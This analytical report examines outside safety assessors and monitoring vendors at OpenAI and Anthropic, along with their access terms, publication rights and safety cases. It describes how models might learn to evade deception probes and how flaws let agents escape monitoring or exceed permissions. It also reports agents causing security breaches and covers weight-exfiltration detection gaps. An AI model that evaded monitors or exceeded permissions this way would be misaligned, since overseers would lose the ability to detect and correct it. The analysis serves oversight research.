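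That partly answers the objection. Researchers can check a factual claim against an outside source, so they would soon notice if a model had learned to satisfy the probe and was still inventing facts. With deception there may be no such check. The lab would want a probe because the model's words and actions looked innocent, and if the probe stopped flagging deception, the lab could not easily tell an honest model from one that had learned to evade the probe.

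The dispute bears directly on the agreement. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that during the two companies' talks, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who is now at Goodfire. One of Goodfire's stated aims at OpenAI is to improve alignment, which could mean anything from reporting a faulty task to changing the reward. When OpenAI's own monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI currently leaves the reward unchanged. Applying the same rule to Goodfire's probes would avoid the most serious danger.

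It would not remove the pressure completely. If OpenAI's researchers keep changing the training tasks in response to Goodfire's reports until the probe stops firing, they have selected a model that the probe does not flag, although a handful of human decisions exert far less pressure than thousands of automatic updates. A sensible safeguard is to keep a second probe, built from different examples, that nobody consults when deciding what to change. If the first probe stops firing and the second does not, the researchers have probably hidden the problem instead of solving it.

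### The $5 billion proposal

OpenAI had considered a much closer relationship. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. IT之家, relaying the same report, attributes the main details to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said a senior OpenAI executive had suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or doing business with it in some other way.

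The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's most recent valuation, which SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) put at $1.25 billion in February. It would also have been more than ten times the reported ceiling on what OpenAI paid for Neptune. The figure comes only from unnamed sources and describes a proposal, not a signed offer. If it is roughly right, OpenAI thought owning the technology and the team was worth far more than an ordinary software licence costs.

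According to the same account, the talks failed because Goodfire's managers believed it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Its independence benefits other labs, which could otherwise have lost a supplier, as Neptune's customers did. It also creates a problem for OpenAI, because researchers who have studied its training runs may later work with its competitors. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably address this risk, but strict limits on moving between clients would be difficult for a small company that plans to serve several labs.

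One of those competitors, Anthropic, is already a shareholder. It took part in the $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced in April 2025. IT之家 reported that Anthropic contributed $1 million and that this was its first direct investment in another start-up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that understanding models' internal mechanisms was "among the best bets" for making the models understandable and steerable, Silicon Valley Daily reported.

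The investment shows that Anthropic values Goodfire's research, but not that Anthropic runs Goodfire's software on Claude. Anthropic's 2% share of the round is too small to suggest much influence over Goodfire. OpenAI evidently did not exclude Goodfire because of the investment, so a vendor's link to a rival does not necessarily rule it out, even for work on training runs.

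## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They inspected OpenAI's own monitors, whereas Goodfire uses its own platform at OpenAI. But an assessor needs to see much of what a monitoring vendor would, so the terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic admit assessors are good evidence of what they might show a vendor.

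METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The Straits Times reports that the two had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on July 21 and earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, so their findings may not describe the current system.

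OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood, but the public received only a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI had a right to redact sensitive information and used it before the summary came out, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR had better terms for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, METR could state that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report. Readers of the October summary have no such assurance. If the summary doesn't mention a problem with OpenAI's human reviewers, for example, readers can't tell whether the reviewers did well, nobody tested them, or OpenAI removed the passage.

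METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, in a separate exercise. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, complained that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones. Access is evidently of limited use to assessors who lack the time or tools to read what the lab gives them.

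METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings, but acknowledged that concern about deterring labs from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. Assessors with this concern may soften their wording even if a lab doesn't demand it.

### The promise of employee-like access

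Both labs had promised outsiders much more in September, before METR and Redwood published their summary. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Charnock and colleagues take this to mean access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Someone at a lab who suspects that a model is cheating can search the training code, question an unreleased model, read what colleagues have written about the problem and ask them about it. In October, METR similarly said that outside experimenters should ideally have the code and infrastructure access of an employee studying the same questions, including the training code and the company's simulation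 tools.

OpenAI soon attached conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors on September 22, and that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense if the finding is a vulnerability that an agent could exploit, but it is harder to justify if the finding is that the lab ignored its own safety procedures, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

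The agreements followed on November 16. OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, as thezvi notes. The table leaves out Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
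| Length | Four months | Not specified | Six weeks from early December |
| Main access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted | Findings, with confidential information redacted | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

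METR's agreement covers the narrowest subject. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but have not settled its scope. That assessment would bear most directly on whether the monitors work.

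### What Apollo and Transluce can do

Apollo Research bases its assessment on its own proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 1, 2026). The proposal names four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and someone would notice if the model did reason about it. Subversion means attempts by the model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors.

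The claim about internal deployment is the hardest to check directly. If an assessor read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's figures imply at least 50 million transcripts a week on its busiest platform, and at that volume a 0.03% rate would allow up to 15,000 attempts a week. Apollo's team of six cannot read enough sessions to do much better, so it has to rely on OpenAI's monitors to pick out the suspicious ones, and its conclusion can be no stronger than its evidence that those monitors work.

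According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Apollo will also receive relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the available reasoning and rewards, and can send prompts to checkpoints. This material is very sensitive and richer than the metrics OpenAI once tracked with Neptune's software. But OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods, and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

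Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. It cannot publish what they say unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could report this only if it confirmed the claim from the logs or OpenAI attested to it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

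These terms improve on the summer's in one respect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI can remove evidence from Apollo's reports, but Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do with their October summary.

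Transluce has a similar right, and promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Transluce can read raw chains of thought, which labs usually hide from customers, and at least one of the models it examines is for internal use only. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff Transluce sends. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

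The public will get no results on internal-only models. Labs often use unreleased models for their own work, so this restriction covers some of the systems for which internal monitoring matters most. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader, roughly eight-week assessment in early 2027.

Transluce can also use some of its own tools on the models. One of its products, Docent, analyses how AI agents behave, though Transluce doesn't say whether it will use Docent at OpenAI. Assessors with thousands of transcripts to read need software much like an offline monitor, and it may be easier to get such software into a lab through an assessment than by selling it. The lab would still have to decide whether to keep using it after the assessors left.

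### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to how little contact the assessors have with staff. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio, she says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx wants interviews because employees can tell an assessor what it has failed to look at.

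An assessor who studies the monitor's records sees only the activity that the monitor covered. An engineer who knows that a cluster has no monitoring could quickly point out the gap, but probably not if the conversation first had to go through the company.

OpenAI denied that the access was shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the company was providing deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for making statements about things they learn informally.

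These replies are a reasonable defence of a pilot but a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI has broken a promise, because Altman himself set the standard of employee-like access. thezvi calls the assessors good choices and welcomes the work, but concludes that the terms fall well short of the pledge. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

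Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, made the same complaint. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that embedded auditing can work only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not just hired for a specific job. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this, given Altman's public commitment.

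The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers it dismissed of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an external safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also alleged misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

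The three dispute OpenAI's account. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and spent their final months pressing for more cooperation on safety across the industry. Public information doesn't settle who is right. Either way, OpenAI employees now have good reason to be careful about what they tell outside assessors, and the list of approved staff will do little to change that.

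### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the agreements, Apollo complained about its own agreement. N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela* recounts TechCrunch's December 4 report on the dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had written on social media that OpenAI interpreted the full scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that, with that scope, Apollo could not credibly judge whether OpenAI's models were acting as their developers intended.

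Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Infobae reports that Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He confirmed that the largest training run meant the reinforcement learning run that had used the most computing power.

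Both men may be describing the same access. The largest reinforcement learning run in OpenAI's history contains a great deal of material, but it is one part of one model's training. That material could help Apollo test whether the run rewarded subversion, but not whether earlier stages of training did. It also could not show whether any model had attempted subversion while doing OpenAI's internal work, because internal deployment produces separate transcripts.

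OpenAI's November description supports Meinke on this point, since OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models for the first stage alone. Chen's best defence is that he was talking about initial access and that negotiations had not finished. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI has set a firm limit or is only moving slowly.

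If access stays this narrow, Apollo may have little to report. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) says Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would still be more honest than a favourable one based on a single run, but it would be of little use to OpenAI, which intends the assessments to complement its safety cases. That gives OpenAI some reason to grant more access before Apollo finishes.

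### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic chose a company with more to lose from a bad report. In mid-September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

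Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture uses the group to promote Anthropic's tools to large companies, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

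More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' September open letter. The signatories want embedded assessors to have no other significant business with the labs, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet. They also want independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

There are still arguments for Accenture. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, estimates that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this sort of evaluation, and a large firm can supply people that small nonprofits cannot. The specialists also have ties to the labs. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but says its access to unreleased models and free computing power encourages it to stay on good terms with them. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of the labs' staff. METR has disclosed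 these ties, and they create weaker incentives than a joint sales business does.

Anthropic has since given METR much better terms than OpenAI has given anyone. The Wall Street Journal reports that under a deal announced in October, METR's staff get "employee-like access" to Anthropic's hardware, offices, internal tools and systems. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures (the designs of the models). Anthropic considers those especially likely to leak.

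OpenAI mostly specifies what an assessor may see, while Anthropic has specified what METR may not see. So if METR's staff at Anthropic found an odd gap in the logs, they could presumably ask about it immediately. An assessor at OpenAI might first have to request a wider scope, which would reveal what it was looking for.

### Control over what assessors publish

Even complete access would do little for the public if the lab could block publication of the findings. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both labs had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The two people said the labs wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

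Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately characterise all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. It's unclear which terms would apply to Faculty. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

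The right to approve a report gives a lab much more power than the right to redact it. Suppose an assessor concludes that a monitor misses most attempts to copy model weights, and supports this with ten transcripts. A lab that could only redact the report could black out the transcripts, but readers would still know the conclusion. With a right of approval, the lab could hold up the report until the assessor softened the conclusion, and readers might never learn that an earlier version existed. Anthropic's terms for new firms are therefore hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of no editorial control, even if Anthropic means them to be temporary.

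Redaction can be contentious too. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. A training method that makes a model more capable may also teach it to cheat, and explaining the cheating might reveal the method.

Assessors have little leverage in these arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

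### A proposed standard

None of the agreements fully meets the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The researchers want assessments to cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. OpenAI's agreements concentrate on alignment. They include access to monitoring records, but the one assessment devoted to monitors still has no agreed scope, and no assessment is devoted to permissions.

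Under the proposal, assessors get any access they ask for unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. Anthropic's deal with METR comes close to this. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can only escalate the request or publish the refusal. Chen's quick reply to Meinke suggests that publicity has some effect.

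The gap in duration is wider. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because models and safeguards change quickly. Anthropic changed the model behind one of its monitors between April and August, and OpenAI was altering its system while METR and Redwood were testing it. A six-week pilot that begins in early December will end by mid-January. If the pilot led straight into another assessment, Apollo's pace of two reports in four months would roughly match the quarterly schedule.

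OpenAI does better on redaction and escalation. It promised Apollo not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, which is almost exactly what Charnock and colleagues propose. Transluce can escalate to the board committee, which fits their recommendation for serious or unresolved concerns. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models fits their proposals less well, because it excludes a whole class of findings whether or not each one is sensitive.

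They also want the lab to publish which recommendations it will adopt and then report its progress. METR and Redwood's review shows the need for this. OpenAI says it fixed the problems, but the people best placed to check the fixes have not done so.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site assessors will learn secrets, sometimes by accident. They suggest separating assessors from unrelated work, logging what they do, and making them wait before joining a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an assessor could be less likely than an employee to carry secrets to a rival, since the employee may be free to change jobs at once. This answers the general fear of leaks well, but it is a weaker answer for a company like Goodfire that plans to serve several labs.

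### What a vendor could expect

OpenAI's agreements with assessors show that secrecy alone does not rule out an outside monitoring vendor. Between them, Apollo, METR and Transluce can see raw chains of thought, training transcripts, rewards, checkpoints and records of what the monitors flagged. A vendor whose monitor reads text would need little else. Many of OpenAI's restrictions concern how information might leave the company. Software running on OpenAI's machines without an internet connection would satisfy those more easily than a human assessor, who can remember what they read.

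A vendor would also avoid arguments over publication, because it could sign an ordinary confidentiality contract covering its customer's failures. It could also do its work without asking to interview anyone. Meinke could complain publicly about OpenAI partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Few software suppliers would want that right, so a lab that disliked the publicity might well find a vendor easier to deal with than an assessor.

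A lab can cite an independent report when politicians or customers ask whether its safeguards work. It would give up that benefit by licensing monitoring software instead, so the vendor would have to justify its access by catching more than the lab's own monitor does.

A runtime monitoring vendor would need broader access than an assessor. OpenAI can choose which models and runs Apollo sees, and can leave out a secret project without making that project less safe. Hiding the project from a runtime monitor would create the kind of gap in which the failures of 2026 occurred. The monitor would also have to keep running after the assessors had finished, and keep up with every change to the lab's systems.

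Narrow access would also make the product worse. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting caused the company to misclassify traffic from its agents, which made the monitors much less likely to read it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A vendor that only scored the sessions it received would never have known that the misclassified ones existed.

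It also matters whether the monitor can interrupt the lab's work. Charnock and colleagues cite the European Central Bank, whose inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems. An offline monitor could work on the same basis because it only has to read logs. A blocking monitor has to be able to interrupt work, and none of the published terms gives an assessor that power.

Another difficulty is that a vendor would probably have several labs as customers. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A vendor could assign separate engineers to each customer, but much of its product's value would come from applying what it learned at one lab to the others. A lab might let the vendor reuse general lessons, such as a better way to word the monitor's instructions, but not anything learned from the lab's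 own models' attempts to evade the monitor.

The labs seem to protect model architecture more carefully than any other secret. Anthropic withholds it even from METR, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it suspected of leaking it. A vendor that reads activations, as Goodfire does, would learn something about a model's design in the course of its work. OpenAI has accepted that risk for Goodfire's researchers, at least on OpenAI's premises. A monitor that reads text, such as Watcher, reveals much less about architecture, so the labs should resist it less.

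That advantage may not last. The dismissed researchers had warned OpenAI about possible new designs that would make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Balesni has publicly supported a proposal to avoid "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its internal numbers rather than readable words. If a lab adopted such a design, a monitor that reads text could no longer read the chain of thought, and its supplier would have to ask for the architectural details that labs are least willing to share.

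## Who decides inside the labs

A vendor that wanted to monitor a lab's agents would need two decisions from the lab. Someone would have to approve the use of its software, and someone would have to decide to rely on it when judging whether a model is safe enough to train or use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for these safety judgements. Neither is known to publish its procurement rules, so any account of how they would approve a purchase is mostly inference.

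The head of a team might be able to approve a trial of an offline monitor on old transcripts, because the trial need not change any safety judgement. Replacing a monitor that a safety judgement depends on would probably involve the company's top leaders.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. When a model reaches what OpenAI calls High capability, staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.

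OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then makes the final decision and provides the resources to carry it out. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

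OpenAI's framework applies to new deployments, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. It also applies when a change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes an existing Safeguards Report out of date. If a report relied on OpenAI's own monitor, replacing that monitor with a vendor's could well be such a change.

OpenAI began writing a separate procedure for training after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the research lead or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each examine the documentation, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would also be held accountable in their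 performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management.

These vetoes apply to training runs, not purchases. But the monitor is part of the case for a run, so any of the three veto holders could in effect reject a vendor's tool by rejecting a case that relied on it. Any of them could also create demand for a vendor's tool by refusing to proceed with only OpenAI's own monitor.

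In November, OpenAI added that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before reaching customers. It described the role of the senior bodies loosely, saying that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording suggests that the group does not see every determination.

The purchase would presumably start below OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The team that runs the company's monitors would have to want the tool, security staff would check the vendor, and lawyers would negotiate the contract. The Safety Advisory Group might first hear of the vendor when its product appeared in a Safeguards Report.

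### What OpenAI requires of a monitor

OpenAI's requirements have become much firmer since 2025. The Preparedness Framework treats monitoring as one of several possible safeguards. Its examples include logs that nobody can edit and an AI monitor that supervises an agent's actions. To test such a monitor, OpenAI's testers could train or play an "arbitrarily adversarial agent" and check that the monitor catches nearly all of its harmful actions.

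By August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring for much of its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI required it whenever the more capable Astra used tools. By November, OpenAI reported that it monitored all internal deployments that involved tools.

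OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, is less specific. It mentions automated detection and human review among the ways to tell whether a model needs more safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| OpenAI document | What it asks of monitoring | Position on outside suppliers |
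|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Offers it as an example of a safeguard | No bar on them, but OpenAI must vet them |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Lists it among ways to spot a need for more safeguards | Silent on tools; OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts |
| Post on pacing development, August 2026 | Requires it for training and evaluations with tools, from Sol's level up | Describes OpenAI's own system; OpenAI intends to "involve external organizations" |
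| Guidelines on safety cases, September 2026 | Recommend live monitoring with a high detection rate | As reported, they concern what the monitor does, not who makes it |

OpenAI's two frameworks permit an outside monitor but don't encourage one. The most relevant part of the Preparedness Framework is its security rules, which call for "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers and software libraries". That requirement covers any software OpenAI buys, and doesn't indicate whether OpenAI would want to buy a runtime monitor.

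OpenAI now believes that frontier training should have "no live internet access", so it has cut its research clusters off from the internet. A monitor on a vendor's servers could not read those training runs unless OpenAI made an opening for it, so a vendor selling to the training teams would almost certainly have to supply software that runs inside the cluster. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* adds that OpenAI recommends attacking every service a model could touch during training, to find weaknesses. It would be sensible to include the monitor in those tests, since it reads the model's output.

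The response rules also matter because they determine how disruptive a false alarm is. Under the August rules, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm from a vendor's monitor connected to this system could therefore call out three teams and halt an expensive run.

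OpenAI may not always follow the rule. If the alert about the agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September was of the highest priority, OpenAI exceeded its own limit by about two hours. According to IT之家, the later guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. That might not have helped here, because somebody responded almost at once. A pause that starts automatically and ends only when a person clears the alert would address delays both before and after someone responds, but it would also interrupt more runs.

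A vendor could win a lab's interest by offering monitoring that uses less computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Apollo advertises 3–5% for Watcher. The two systems do different amounts of work on different activity, so these figures don't show that Watcher is more efficient. But a vendor that could match OpenAI's detection rate at half the overhead would free a great deal of computing power for research, which would give the executives who allocate it a reason to consider the vendor's product.

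### Anthropic's policy and Risk Reports

At Anthropic the corresponding policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, which works alongside Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on LessWrong, notes that under the 2025 version Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. The comparison also quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the same bodies may no longer approve the same things.

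The Risk Reports serve much the same purpose as a safety case. The monitors Anthropic described in its 2026 reports were its own, which is evidence of its practice but not of a rule against buying a monitor from a third party.

If Anthropic adopted a vendor's tool, the plan would fit in the Roadmap and the evidence that it worked would fit in a Risk Report. The tool might make the most difference on the traffic where the cyber incidents happened, of which Anthropic sampled only 0.2%. A monitor cheap enough to read all of that traffic would be directly relevant to Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk. However, Anthropic could get much of the same benefit by running its existing monitor more often.

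### A vendor's monitor as evidence in a safety case

Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and notes that a safety case can inform internal deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

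Suppose a lab wants to claim that if an internal agent tried to copy the model's weights, the lab would stop it in time. The claim holds only if several others do:

- the monitor reads every session in which an agent could try
- it flags the attempt
- a person or an automatic control responds before the copying is finished
- the agent cannot switch the monitor off or alter its records

A vendor can supply evidence mainly for the second of these. The lab has to establish the others itself, because they depend on its own network, staff and permissions.

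Even for the second, the vendor's published results would not be enough, because they come from other companies' agents. The lab would need to run its own attacks, and a stronger claim would require more of them. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks, the lab would need to run about 300 realistic attacks with no misses. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, the lab would need about 3,000, again with no misses.

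A lab that already has a monitor should care less about the vendor's overall detection rate than about how many attacks it catches that the lab's own monitor misses. If *m* is the share of attacks that the lab's monitor misses, and *v* is the share of those misses that the vendor's monitor catches, then

combined detection = 1 − *m*(1 − *v*).

Suppose the lab tries 1,000 attacks and its own monitor misses 200. The vendor's monitor also catches 800 of the 1,000. If the two fail independently, the vendor's monitor catches 160 of the 200 misses, and together they detect 96% of the attacks. If they miss mostly the same attacks and the vendor's monitor catches only 20 of the 200, together they detect 82%, which would hardly justify a second system with its own false alarms. The vendor could truthfully advertise an 80% detection rate in either case. The lab can tell which case applies only by testing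 the vendor's monitor on the attacks its own monitor missed, which are among the details it most wants to keep secret. The vendor could avoid this problem by giving the lab a copy to test privately.

The lab would also need to know how the product fails. A monitor might skip the middle of a very long transcript, or let an action through when its grading model takes too long to respond. A test on short sessions with a fast connection might miss either fault. The lab can accept a known weakness in a safety case if something else covers it, so a vendor that documents its product's weaknesses is more useful than one that only reports a high score.

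Updates are difficult because the evidence applies only to the version the lab tested. The Preparedness Framework requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve changes, with more than one person approving those to critical systems, and to keep a way to restore the previous state, so a vendor could not send out a new version overnight. The evidence can also become outdated when the vendor changes nothing. Watcher's default graders are models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and if one of those companies retired its model, Apollo would have to choose another and its customers would have to test the monitor again.

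The safety case should also address the vendor's continued supply, for the same reason. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk should include foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". The vendor's bankruptcy or sale to a competitor would be an obvious condition to list. The lab could limit the damage by running its own monitor alongside the vendor's, with the safety case relying on the vendor only for the improvement over the lab's own monitor. That would cost more, but losing the vendor would then weaken the safety case without invalidating it.

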